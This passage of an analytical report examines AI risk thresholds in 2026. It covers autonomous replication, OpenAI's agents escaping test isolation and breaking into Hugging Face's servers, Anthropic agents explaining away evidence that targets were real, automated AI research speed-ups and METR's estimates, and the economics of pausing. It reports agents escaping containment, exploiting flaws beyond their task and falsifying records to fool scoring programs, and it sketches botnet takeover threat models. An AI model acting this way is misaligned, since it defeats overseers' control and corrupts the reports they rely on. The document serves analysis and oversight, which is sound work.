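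### Warning shot or containment failure

Amodei takes the most alarming view of the incident. In September 2026, he wrote that he was worried that within 6 to 12 months (about March to September 2027), a swarm as misaligned as OpenAI's but more capable could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked machines under common control. He thought this might cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, and that the potential damage would keep growing if AI became more powerful without the necessary guardrails.

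A swarm could build a botnet without being capable of ARA. OpenAI's agents controlled Hugging Face's servers remotely while their own model stayed at OpenAI, and a more capable swarm might do the same to many more machines. But the developer could end that by switching off the model, if it noticed in time. To persist after that, the botnet would need direction from a model running outside the developer's systems, such as a copy of the frontier model made from stolen weights, or a small open-weight model that the swarm leaves on the hijacked machines. The second option is somewhat like the worm in the Toronto experiment, though that worm faced no defenders. The evidence makes a large, persistent botnet quite believable, but gives much less support to Amodei's date or to the idea that the botnet would cover the entire internet.

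METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that agents inside AI companies could plausibly start small deployments that spring without human knowledge or permission, but could not make them highly robust. METR expected their robustness to increase substantially in the following months.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, wrote in the subtitle of her personal post *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, published on Planned Obsolescence, that the incident might be the last such warning we get.

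Others mainly see bad containment. McKerchar's *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, published by the security company Sophos, calls the OpenAI case "more of a containment story than an attacker story" and argues that the security fundamentals of the past three decades still determine the outcome. The computer scientists Cal Newport and Alan Woodward likewise see badly isolated tests doing what they were built to do. An agent told to break into a computer, with its safeguards weakened, will try to break into computers, and it may reach ones outside the test if the isolation has gaps.

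This describes the Anthropic incidents fairly well. The agents had internet access by mistake, and Anthropic believes properly isolating the tests would have prevented the incidents. It also thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

The OpenAI case fits less well. OpenAI had intended to isolate its agents, and they got out partly by exploiting previously unknown flaws. The earliest attempts to get online, in early May, came from agents that were trying to complete a spreadsheet and find a protein database, not doing hacking exercises. And although ExploitGym's tasks involve attacking software, attacking Hugging Face is not one of them. McKerchar is probably right that better security would have prevented most of the damage. But a company that has to rely on containment needs to know how well its agents can escape it, and in July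 OpenAI's agents were better at escaping than OpenAI had expected.

### Which definition people use

People who disagree about whether agents have crossed the threshold often define it differently. If a single working copy is enough, as it was for the Fudan researchers, agents crossed it in 2024. Wijk's draft set a higher threshold, and METR's late 2025 definition raised it again by requiring agents to evade attempts to shut them down.

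The choice of standard matters most for shutdown. Wijk would have accepted either hidden traces or several different sources of computing power as a sign of resilience. By July, OpenAI's agents had footholds at several companies, and about 7% of the agents in the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues studied had succeeded in making their records misstate what they had done. These were small trials meant to fool the scoring program, and the investigators found no sign that the agents were trying to deceive people. Even so, someone could reasonably argue that such agents would be plausibly resilient if they had their own weights and a place to run them. This evidence falls well short of METR's later standard, because OpenAI shut down the agents within days of recognising what they had done.

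Much of the alarm in 2026 was also about agents escaping their developers, which the ARA definition leaves out. The OpenAI incident mostly involved agents escaping a test environment. People who see escape as the danger will take the incident as proof that agents have crossed the threshold, while those worried about agents funding themselves with their own income will see little change.

### Whether conduct in a test counts

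The agents were being tested, but that matters little for judging what they *can* do. Hugging Face's servers were real, and an agent that can break into them during a test has the skill to do so at other times. The test conditions matter more for judging what agents *tend* to do, because these agents were told to hack something and had fewer safeguards than usual.

Anthropic changed its explanation of its incidents between July and September. It first described them as closer to operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. A closer look suggested that the model had been explaining away evidence that the systems were real. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with clearer evidence, the model acknowledged more readily that it might do harm but carried on much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic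 now attributes that incident to biased reasoning and recklessness, so the model's statements that it was in a test do little to excuse its actions.

Newer models behaved better in a simulated version of the same scenario. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true. Anthropic thinks improved training may explain much of the progress, but warns that the results may not carry over to the real world. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the newer models behaved better because of better training or because they were aware of being tested. If they behaved better because they were aware of being tested, the lower rate would be weak evidence of safer behavior outside a test.

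In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). It based its view that the models had no severe and general misalignment partly on the assessment it carries out on each model. But Anthropic later admitted that its testing before release had not warned it of the misalignment in the July incidents. That misalignment was narrower than the kind the risk report was trying to rule out, since the models never pursued anything beyond their assigned exercise, but the failure to detect it is still a reason to trust the tests less.

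Outsiders have had limited means of checking that assessment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined it for METR in October. They described their work as relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the risk report, so they could judge whether the argument held together but could not check the evidence behind it. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but METR reported that the company redacted nothing and that METR changed none of its conclusions during publication. METR has also signed an agreement to investigate the four incidents, with access to transcripts and staff, which should provide a firmer basis for judging how the models behave.

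The dispute over what the agents intended doesn't settle whether an agent is capable of ARA, because the threshold is about ability. The dispute matters a great deal to someone worried that a developer's own agents will break away unprompted, but hardly matters to someone worried about a thief retraining the model.

### How much warning a threshold should give

Developers could wait until an agent has completed the whole cycle of earning, copying and surviving before treating the threshold as met. If the first demonstration were outside a laboratory, it would come too late, because it might be impossible to recall the copies. A demonstration in a sealed laboratory would be safer, but it would have to include realistic defenders. It would also give useful warning only if a more capable agent were not already operating elsewhere.

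Developers could instead act on partial evidence, but they would risk a false alarm. If the ability to adapt and steal computing power were enough to justify a pause, they would have to stop now, although rogue agents that can support themselves might still be years away. People who expect that gap to be long, or who think better isolation will deal with the problem, have good reason to want more proof, but those who expect a short gap do not.

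The events of 2026 suggest that companies can be slow to act even after someone has noticed a problem. An OpenAI team saw agents using the first board in late May, but the company didn't begin to contain them until 20 July, about eight weeks later. If a threshold gave six months' warning, a delay like that would use up nearly a third of it. The delay would be worse if agents could already replicate, because a population that grew by 5% a day while nobody was shutting down copies would be about 15 times larger after eight weeks.

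The right margin also depends on how long safeguards take. Isolating a test environment takes weeks or months, but aligning models better takes longer. Amodei believes that an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. If his figure of 6 to 12 months is also right, a threshold that left enough time would have had to come a year or two earlier, before agents could do most of what they did in July. But he thinks slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time could not yet act coherently as agents and developers had little to learn from studying them.

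## Automated AI research as a different trigger

An agent that does AI research for its developer can make the world more dangerous without earning money, stealing servers or escaping, because the developer gives it the computers and access it needs for the work. If the agent helps to build a more capable model, that model can do more of the research on the next one, a loop researchers call recursive self-improvement. Many labs and evaluators now watch for this loop more closely than for autonomous replication. A threshold for it has to measure how fast a whole company's research is progressing, which is harder to test than what one agent can do.

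### How faster research uses up time

Suppose that, at the usual pace, a developer is 24 months away from a model that needs much better safeguards, and that those safeguards will take 20 months to build. The developer has four months to spare. If AI then doubles the pace of capability research, the model arrives in 12 months. AI will also speed up work on the safeguards, but if that work goes only 1.5 times as fast, it will take a little over 13 months. The developer is now late, but a test of replication would not detect the change, because none of the existing models has become more dangerous.

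These numbers are only illustrative, but safety research may well speed up less than capability research, because its success is often harder to check than a benchmark score.

How bad this gets depends on whether the speed-up leads to further speed-ups. If AI doubles the pace of progress only once, eight years' worth of progress at the old rate takes four years. If the pace doubles again after every two years' worth of progress, the same eight years' worth takes less than two years, and the last quarter takes about six weeks.

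Specialists disagree about how seriously to take automated AI research, the subject of a workshop that Toner, Beers and colleagues report on in *When AI Builds AI*. Some observers expect full automation to make capabilities rise rapidly and leave people less able to understand and control AI. Others regard the use of AI in research as mundane. The loss of understanding would be a problem even if capabilities rose at a moderate pace, because staff who no longer do the research themselves are less able to notice when an agent does it badly or dishonestly.

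### Anthropic's threshold and its August verdict

Anthropic's policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the July 2026 definition as two conditions:

1. Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to advance twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
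2. The cause is plausibly AI automating the research, and not faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

The company can therefore cross the threshold on the strength of a forecast, and it need not prove that AI is the cause.

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report rated the risk from automated research as "low". According to ai.rud.is, it did so with "noticeably less conviction" than before, because models had saturated its best task-based tests. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code going into Anthropic's production software. Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace.

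A private version, which METR read, was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". That criticism seems right, because the public needs to know when a company's estimate is this close to its own threshold.

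The factor of two is also ambiguous. Benzinga describes Anthropic's August estimate as a comparison with how fast the work would go without AI. The threshold, as Cotra summarises it, compares today's pace with the pace in the past. The two comparisons can differ if new ideas are getting harder to find. Research without AI would then have slowed down, so AI could double the speed of today's research while barely raising it above the historical rate.

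METR had criticised Anthropic's reasoning on this risk before, in a review of the February 2026 Risk Report. METR (2026) agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research, but mainly because of other evidence. It found that Anthropic's survey of how staff used the model provided little evidence either way, because the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a large speed-up well before full automation, a possibility that had become the main question by the autumn.

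### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, some of METR's staff worked inside Anthropic, together putting in roughly the hours of 2.5 full-time employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they had about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff and internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls the arrangement "employee-like access", but Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

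The evidence that METR could publish rests mainly on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The research group Epoch AI has built a similar index from individual questions. In the usual model for such an index, the probability that an AI model answers a question correctly is:

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the difficulty of the question, and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch AI finds the values that best fit all the results, then sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150.

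METR compared how quickly Anthropic's scores rose before and after October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2; METR would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 |
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

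The confidence interval understates the uncertainty, because different choices of method give estimates well below 1.5. METR's estimate is lower when it includes other developers' models, and it offers two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

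The result depends heavily on the scores of unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that public models alone could suggest a single jump when Anthropic released Mythos, with progress otherwise continuing at its old rate. The internal models' scores make that reading hard to sustain. He also notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that their expectations biased the result.

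Faster progress does not by itself show that AI is doing the research. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, and attributed this to reasoning models, which were invented by people. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up at Anthropic. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and that other factors probably played a part in late 2025. On a simple reading, if the pace has risen from 1 to 2, AI contributed 0.8 of the increase, and the pace without it would be 1.2. AI alone would then not have doubled the pace, but the second condition of Anthropic's threshold requires only a plausible attribution.

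Anthropic redacted key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Publishing this evidence might not have settled the matter. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were very uncertain about it.

Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion on it. That division would have been useful evidence of whether safety work is keeping pace, which partly determines how dangerous a speed-up is.

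In its companion review of the August Risk Report, METR judged that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold. These judgements are compatible because an early warning is supposed to come at about the point when a company is moving much faster with AI's help but people still direct the crucial work. Bot Mutiny reports METR's finding that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, although researchers had seen "signs of life".

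In the first week of November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. By 10 November, it had determined that it had met the threshold.

### What a doubling implies about researchers

Cotra argued on 6 November that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted material. She also argued that for overall progress to double, researchers would have to work much more than twice as fast.

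Cotra's reasoning starts from effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gains from better methods. Suppose computing power and better methods each used to contribute half of the growth in effective compute. If total growth doubles while computing power grows at the same rate as before, progress in methods has to triple. If methods used to contribute two thirds, their progress has to rise by a factor of 2.5. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

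Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, progress in methods is proportional to the square root of each. To double or triple progress with the same computing power for experiments, a company would need four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises her estimate to about ten times as much, because a company that makes discoveries faster also uses up the easy ones faster. Informal reports from Anthropic staff put the figure at about 12.

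This argument is useful, but its result depends heavily on the assumption that labour and experiments matter equally. If methods have to improve 2.5 times as fast, labour has to rise about sixfold with equal weights. It has to rise less than fourfold if labour has a weight of 0.7 and experiments 0.3, and about 21-fold if those weights are reversed. The staff reports only weakly support any of these figures, since METR's own research has found that people's answers to such questions are poorly calibrated.

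Cotra also concludes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. This holds only if the speed-up compounds. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop research from accelerating further. This is some evidence for compounding, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, and a bottleneck may not be visible until a company reaches it.

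### Why these thresholds are getting harder to measure

METR's capability update of 20 November covers publicly available models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

One difficulty is that the tests become too easy as models improve. METR rates tasks by how long they take people, and on the recent trend the length of task that leading models can complete doubles about every four months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer. Such tasks take a lot of work to calibrate. If each of 20 tasks takes a month and three people attempt each one, the timings alone require five years of skilled work. If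 the trend continues, a set of tasks four times too long for today's models would be useful for only about eight months.

A saturated test also makes an index like AECI unreliable. On the curve above, moving from 98% to 99% correct takes about as much extra ability as moving from 50% to 67%. On a 200-question test, the first gain means answering two more questions correctly and the second means answering more than 30, so a couple of badly written questions could look like a large change in the pace of progress.

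Open-ended research is harder still, because no program can grade the answers. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff did not consider any of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers have made models much better at coding and mathematics by training them on problems whose answers a computer can check, but it may take months to find out whether a new research direction works.

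The weakness in judgement could limit the whole loop. If AI did 80% of a researcher's work instantly and could not help with the rest, the researcher would work at most five times as fast. Cotra's tenfold estimate therefore requires that the work AI cannot speed up took no more than a tenth of researchers' time before AI. If judgement takes more time than that, progress might level off until models improve at it. But a model could go from useless to useful at such tasks quite suddenly, and a score of zero doesn't show how close it is.

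Comparing people who work with and without AI can understate how much time it saves, even though this seems a more direct test. Developers who are used to AI tend to hold back the tasks where it would save them the most time, in case the experimenter tells them to do the work by hand. Output is not a much better measure. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* put the code written per engineer at eight times its earlier level, but the company called this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

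### Google DeepMind's contrary evidence

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that AI had not significantly sped up its progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI was writing most of the company's production code, but its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, but Google DeepMind attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

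This is evidence against the idea that any lab whose AI writes most of its code must be accelerating. It is weaker evidence against METR's finding, because Anthropic may use its models differently and Google DeepMind was also assessing itself. The difference between the two baselines matters here too, because a steady rate could mean that AI is making up for research getting harder.

That might also explain a remark made a month later by Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at Google DeepMind. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. Alternatively, the situation may have changed since October, or he may have been using the term loosely for any help that AI gives in building its successors. The company's October figures are more informative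 than the remark, but they may already be out of date.

### The option to pause

Anthropic proposed in June 2026 that the world should have the option to pause AI development, citing recursive self-improvement as its reason. Besides lines of code, its evidence included Claude's success rate on the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks, which Tom's Hardware reports had risen by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76%. Anthropic also tests each new model by asking it to make training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made the code roughly three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic published these figures days after filing to go public, and nobody outside the company had audited them.

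Anthropic asked for the ability to stop, but said it would slow down or pause only if rivals at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, because a halt by one company would merely change who was in the lead. On this view, the research threshold marks when a joint pause might be needed, and no single developer has to act on it.

OpenAI replied that governments should decide. There is a strong case for this, since a pause would affect everyone and companies have a financial interest in the decision. But a government would need to know how fast research was moving inside the labs, and the best evidence is private. Mowshowitz, following a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper, wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic for METR's full report. Without the power to obtain such evidence, the officials deciding on a pause would have to rely on the same redacted account as the public.

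## Whether more capable agents strengthen the case for pausing

A pause helps only if the developer can use the time to make its models safer and rivals do not use it to build more dangerous ones. More capable agents affect both conditions, sometimes making one easier to meet and the other harder. An agent can therefore become more dangerous without giving its developer a good reason to pause.

### What developers could learn during a pause

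Amodei's main objection to a pause in 2023 is that nobody knew a good way to use the extra time. Models then were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks, so researchers could not study why a model resorts to them. He compares trying to do so to learning about human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong.

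The events of 2026 partly support his view. Anthropic learned something about how Mythos 5 reasoned its way past a warning by rerunning parts of a transcript with clearer signs that the targets were real. GPT-4 could not have got far enough into a company's systems for anyone to study this.

But alignment research is only one use for extra time. In 2023, companies could have improved their security, and governments could have set up testing bodies, passed laws or opened talks with China. None of that requires capable agents, and much of it takes years. Anthropic complained in February 2026 that government action on AI safety had moved slowly over the previous three years, so an earlier start would have been useful. But it is doubtful that a pause would have made governments start earlier, since lawmakers had less to be alarmed about in 2023.

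In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom builds an idea like Amodei's into a formal model. In the model, until developers have artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term he deliberately leaves loose, safety researchers work on weaker systems and make moderate progress. Once they have AGI, they can probe it, adjust it and use it to help with the research. He expects a "safety windfall" of very rapid progress for weeks or months, then fast progress for about another year, after which the easier problems run out.

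On this view, the best time to pause is after AGI exists but before anyone deploys it widely. Bostrom's slogan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", and in some of his scenarios it is even worth speeding up to reach the windfall sooner. So the claim that researchers learn more from better models does not by itself support stopping now, because it could equally support waiting for next year's models, from which they will learn even more.

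Waiting has two problems. First, Bostrom assumes that researchers can run the finished system in a constrained environment before launching it, but OpenAI's agents broke out of such an environment during testing in July 2026. If studying a model is dangerous, some of the risk arrives before the windfall. Second, the developer must be able to stop when the time comes. Bostrom notes that the leading company is only a few months ahead, which might not cover even the productive first year.

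### What waiting costs

Delay also postpones any benefits AI would bring. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day, and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

In Bostrom's simplest calculation, people live an average of 40 more years without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, assuming it would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Launching it immediately then raises average life expectancy unless the chance that it kills everyone is above about 97%. The threshold is so high because the possible gain is so large. The calculation is a poor guide to policy because few people would accept a 90% chance of dying now for a 10% chance of living for centuries. His later models allow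 for some of that reluctance.

He also asks how long it is worth waiting while safety research reduces the risk. The best delay, in years, is:

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[ *p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ]

Here *p* is the risk of launching today and *r* is the rate at which research reduces it. The yearly death rate is *m*₀ before the launch (1/40) and *m*₁ after a successful one (1/1,400). If the formula gives a negative number, the best delay is zero. Roughly, waiting is worthwhile as long as a year's research cuts the risk by more than the share of people who die of other causes that year, about 2.5%.

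The formula gives these delays:

| Risk if launched today | Research cuts risk by 5% a year | By 20% a year | By 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 0.6 years |
| 20% | None | 3.2 years | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 8.8 years | 7.3 years | 3.9 years |

The cuts are proportional, so a 20% cut lowers a 10% risk to 8%. At a starting risk of 20%, waiting isn't worthwhile if research cuts the risk by only 5% a year, but if it cuts the risk by 20% a year, it is worth waiting more than three years. This is close to Amodei's argument about 2023 and now. A higher starting risk also justifies a longer delay. So if agents are becoming both more dangerous and more instructive to study, the case for a pause of a few years gets stronger, at least for someone who controls all AI development worldwide.

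The result depends heavily on whose interests count. Bostrom considers only people alive today and leaves future generations for later work. An earlier paper, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021), weighs the risk from superintelligence against the other dangers to humanity's survival that accumulate during a delay. By Bostrom's account, the best time to launch in that model is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the yearly background danger. If that danger is 0.1% a year, the starting risk is 20% and research cuts it by 20% a year, the best delay is about 17 years, not three. Even so, Binder was surprised by how easily a final risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble.

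The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, treats Bostrom's paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI and finds that position abhorrent. In a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, one commenter predicted that people would quote its surgery metaphor in favour of speed, although the calculation behind it leaves out almost every moral and practical problem. A reply defended the calculation as one component of a more complex moral view, which seems a fair description of what the paper can offer. Bostrom says the paper does not support any particular policy.

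He also lists ways a pause could backfire. If it came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered. An exemption for national security could move the work into secret military projects. A temporary halt could also become permanent, and nobody would ever get the benefits. Most of these dangers are greater for a government ban than for a leading company that slows down on its own, because the company's pause ends naturally when a competitor catches up.

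### When one developer stops and its rival does not

No single developer controls the world's timing, so each has to consider who would get ahead if it stopped. Suppose a developer has a chance *s* of being the first to build a very powerful model, and otherwise a rival gets there first. If the risk of catastrophe is *a* when the developer is first and *b* when the rival is, the total risk is:

*s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *b*

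The figures below are illustrative. In the upper half of the table, the developer is twice as safe as its rival. In the lower half, more capable models have made the two companies much more dangerous and brought them closer together in safety.

| Situation | Chance of being first (*s*) | Developer's risk (*a*) | Rival's risk (*b*) | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less capable models, both continue | 40% | 10% | 20% | 16% |
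| Less capable models, developer pauses alone | 20% | 5% | 20% | 17% |
| Less capable models, both pause | 40% | 5% | 10% | 8% |
| More capable models, both continue | 40% | 30% | 35% | 33% |
| More capable models, developer pauses alone | 20% | 10% | 35% | 30% |

A developer that pauses alone makes the world slightly less safe with the less capable models, because it halves its own risk but gives a more dangerous rival much of its chance of being first. With the more capable models, pausing alone makes the world safer.

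The higher danger did not cause the reversal. If capability had tripled both risks, to 30% and 60%, and a pause still halved the developer's own risk, the total risk would be 48% if the developer continued and 51% if it paused alone. Pausing alone would still be the worse choice, by a wider margin than before.

The most important factor is how much safer the developer is than its rival. By taking part in the race, the developer lowers the total risk by *s* × (*b* − *a*), compared with a world in which the rival is certain to win. In the upper half of the table, that reduction is 40% of 10 points, or 4 points. If the developer pauses alone, the reduction shrinks to 3 points, because the developer is safer but less likely to be first. In the lower half, the developer is hardly safer than its rival, so continuing lowers the risk by only 2 points, while pausing alone lowers it by 5. When a pause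 halves both the developer's risk and its chance of being first, pausing alone leads to a lower total risk than continuing only if the rival is less than one and a half times as dangerous as the developer would be without the pause.

The reversal also depends on an assumption about how much the pause reduces the developer's risk. The pause cuts that risk by half in the upper part of the table and by two thirds in the lower part, in line with Amodei's view that developers learn more from better models. This assumption matters less than the other one, because halving the risk from 30% to 15% would still bring the total down to 31%.

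The length of the pause matters too. Even with the less capable models, the developer's chance of being first could fall from 40% to about 27% before the total risk rose, so a company with a real lead can use some of it to pause without raising that risk. With the more capable models, the chance could fall as low as 8%.

More dangerous agents strengthen the case for one developer to pause alone only if a developer's care no longer makes much difference to safety, or if pausing would lose it little of its lead. Amodei argues in his November essay that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it. If so, a careful developer is much safer than a careless one and should stay in the race. Lifland doubts that anyone is within a year or two of knowing how to align superintelligence. If he is right, a careful developer is only slightly safer than a careless one, so little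 is lost if it pauses.

The 2026 incidents are weak evidence that companies differ only slightly in how careful they are. Anthropic presents itself as unusually careful, and its agents also broke into real systems, though Amodei says such incidents at other companies were less severe than OpenAI's. Companies are also bad judges of this difference. They cannot all be more careful than their competitors, but, as Felstead (2026) observes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, each lab might believe that it is and conclude that it should keep going.

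A joint pause cuts the total risk in the upper half of the table from 16% to 8%. If it cut both risks in the lower half by two thirds, the total there would fall from 33% to 11%. The reduction grows from 8 percentage points to 22, so more dangerous agents strengthen the case for pausing together, whatever the difference between the companies.

The formula also assumes that only the winner's model can cause the catastrophe. That may be true of superintelligence, but it is not true of accidents with agents, which can happen at any company that runs them. If two companies independently face risks of 10% and 20%, the chance that at least one has a disaster is 28%. If the first cuts its risk to 5%, the chance falls to 24%. One company's pause therefore reduces this kind of risk even if no other company pauses, provided its customers do not move to a more careless competitor.

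### Why companies want to slow down together

Anthropic dropped its unilateral duty to pause in February 2026, mainly because it feared that less careful rivals would set the pace of development. That reason resembles the upper half of the table. Anthropic had also become less confident that its example would influence others, after finding that politicians had come to care more about competitiveness and economic growth.

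Anthropic's example had some effect, though. Within a few months of its first Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks. This matters because the table assumes that a rival's risk stays the same when the developer pauses alone. With the less capable models, the rival's risk would only have to fall from 20% to below 18.75% for a lone pause to be worthwhile. But a rival would have to sacrifice far more to halt development than to adopt a similar policy, so what happened in 2023 is not a reliable guide to whether rivals would copy a pause.

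Many employees also want collective action. The July statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asked the US government to support international work on technical and political ways to control the pace of automated AI research. It eventually had 1,386 signatories from frontier AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They asked for the ability to slow down, which they said the world lacked, but not for a pause. They also warned that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone.

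The signatories disagreed about who should begin. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the company Safe Superintelligence, said the plan would work only internationally and that a bad implementation could make things worse. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted labs to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. The number of senior signatories shows that worry about the pace is common inside the labs, but not that the signatories would accept any particular limit.

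Their employers went further on 12 September. Amodei published his first pacing essay at 10 a.m. in Washington, and *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) records the replies. Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right" an hour later. By early afternoon, Sam Altman of OpenAI had agreed "that we need to pace the frontier". That evening, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the essay pointed towards the right path, but that "the details need working through".

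Amodei promised to give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Musk and Hassabis endorsed slowing down but made no such commitment, and none of the four said what rate of progress would be too fast. Still, after their agreement, no company could use the excuse that its rivals saw no reason to slow down.

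*Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, describes the companies' position as a kind of prisoner's dilemma. In such a dilemma, each side does better by carrying on, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both stopped.

That description fits the companies' commercial interests better than their interest in safety. Suppose that, in the upper half of the table, the rival pauses and cuts its risk to 10% while the developer carries on. The total risk is then 10% whoever wins, compared with 8% if both pause. A developer that cared only about total risk would want to join the pause once it could verify that the rival had stopped, so verification might be enough to hold it to an agreement. A developer that also wanted to win the market would be tempted to continue, so the agreement would need penalties.

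Developers have a large commercial incentive not to pause. Martin notes that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations of more than a trillion dollars, and that AI stocks fell after the September statements. However, Altman said OpenAI would delay its share sale because of safety concerns.

### Charges of self-interest

Critics suspected the leading companies of seeking regulatory capture, which means shaping regulation to protect their own position. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of making the case to stop open source and concentrate enormous power in Anthropic. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that complex safety rules would act as barriers to entry, because Anthropic can afford the staff to comply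 with them and a ten-person start-up cannot.

The objection about start-ups is weak against rules for frontier training, which no ten-person company can afford to do. California's SB 53 shows that a law can apply only to developers who use more than a certain amount of computing power. The complaint about concentrated power is harder to dismiss. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would let frontier developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", but a joint slowdown that preserves everyone's position is most attractive to the leading developer.

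In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives cause a race to the bottom, but doubts that Anthropic, as the company winning the race, should regulate it. His newsletter about the article, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), observes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's share sale. It also objects to Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to banking supervisors, because supervisors have an effect only when the government can impose serious penalties.

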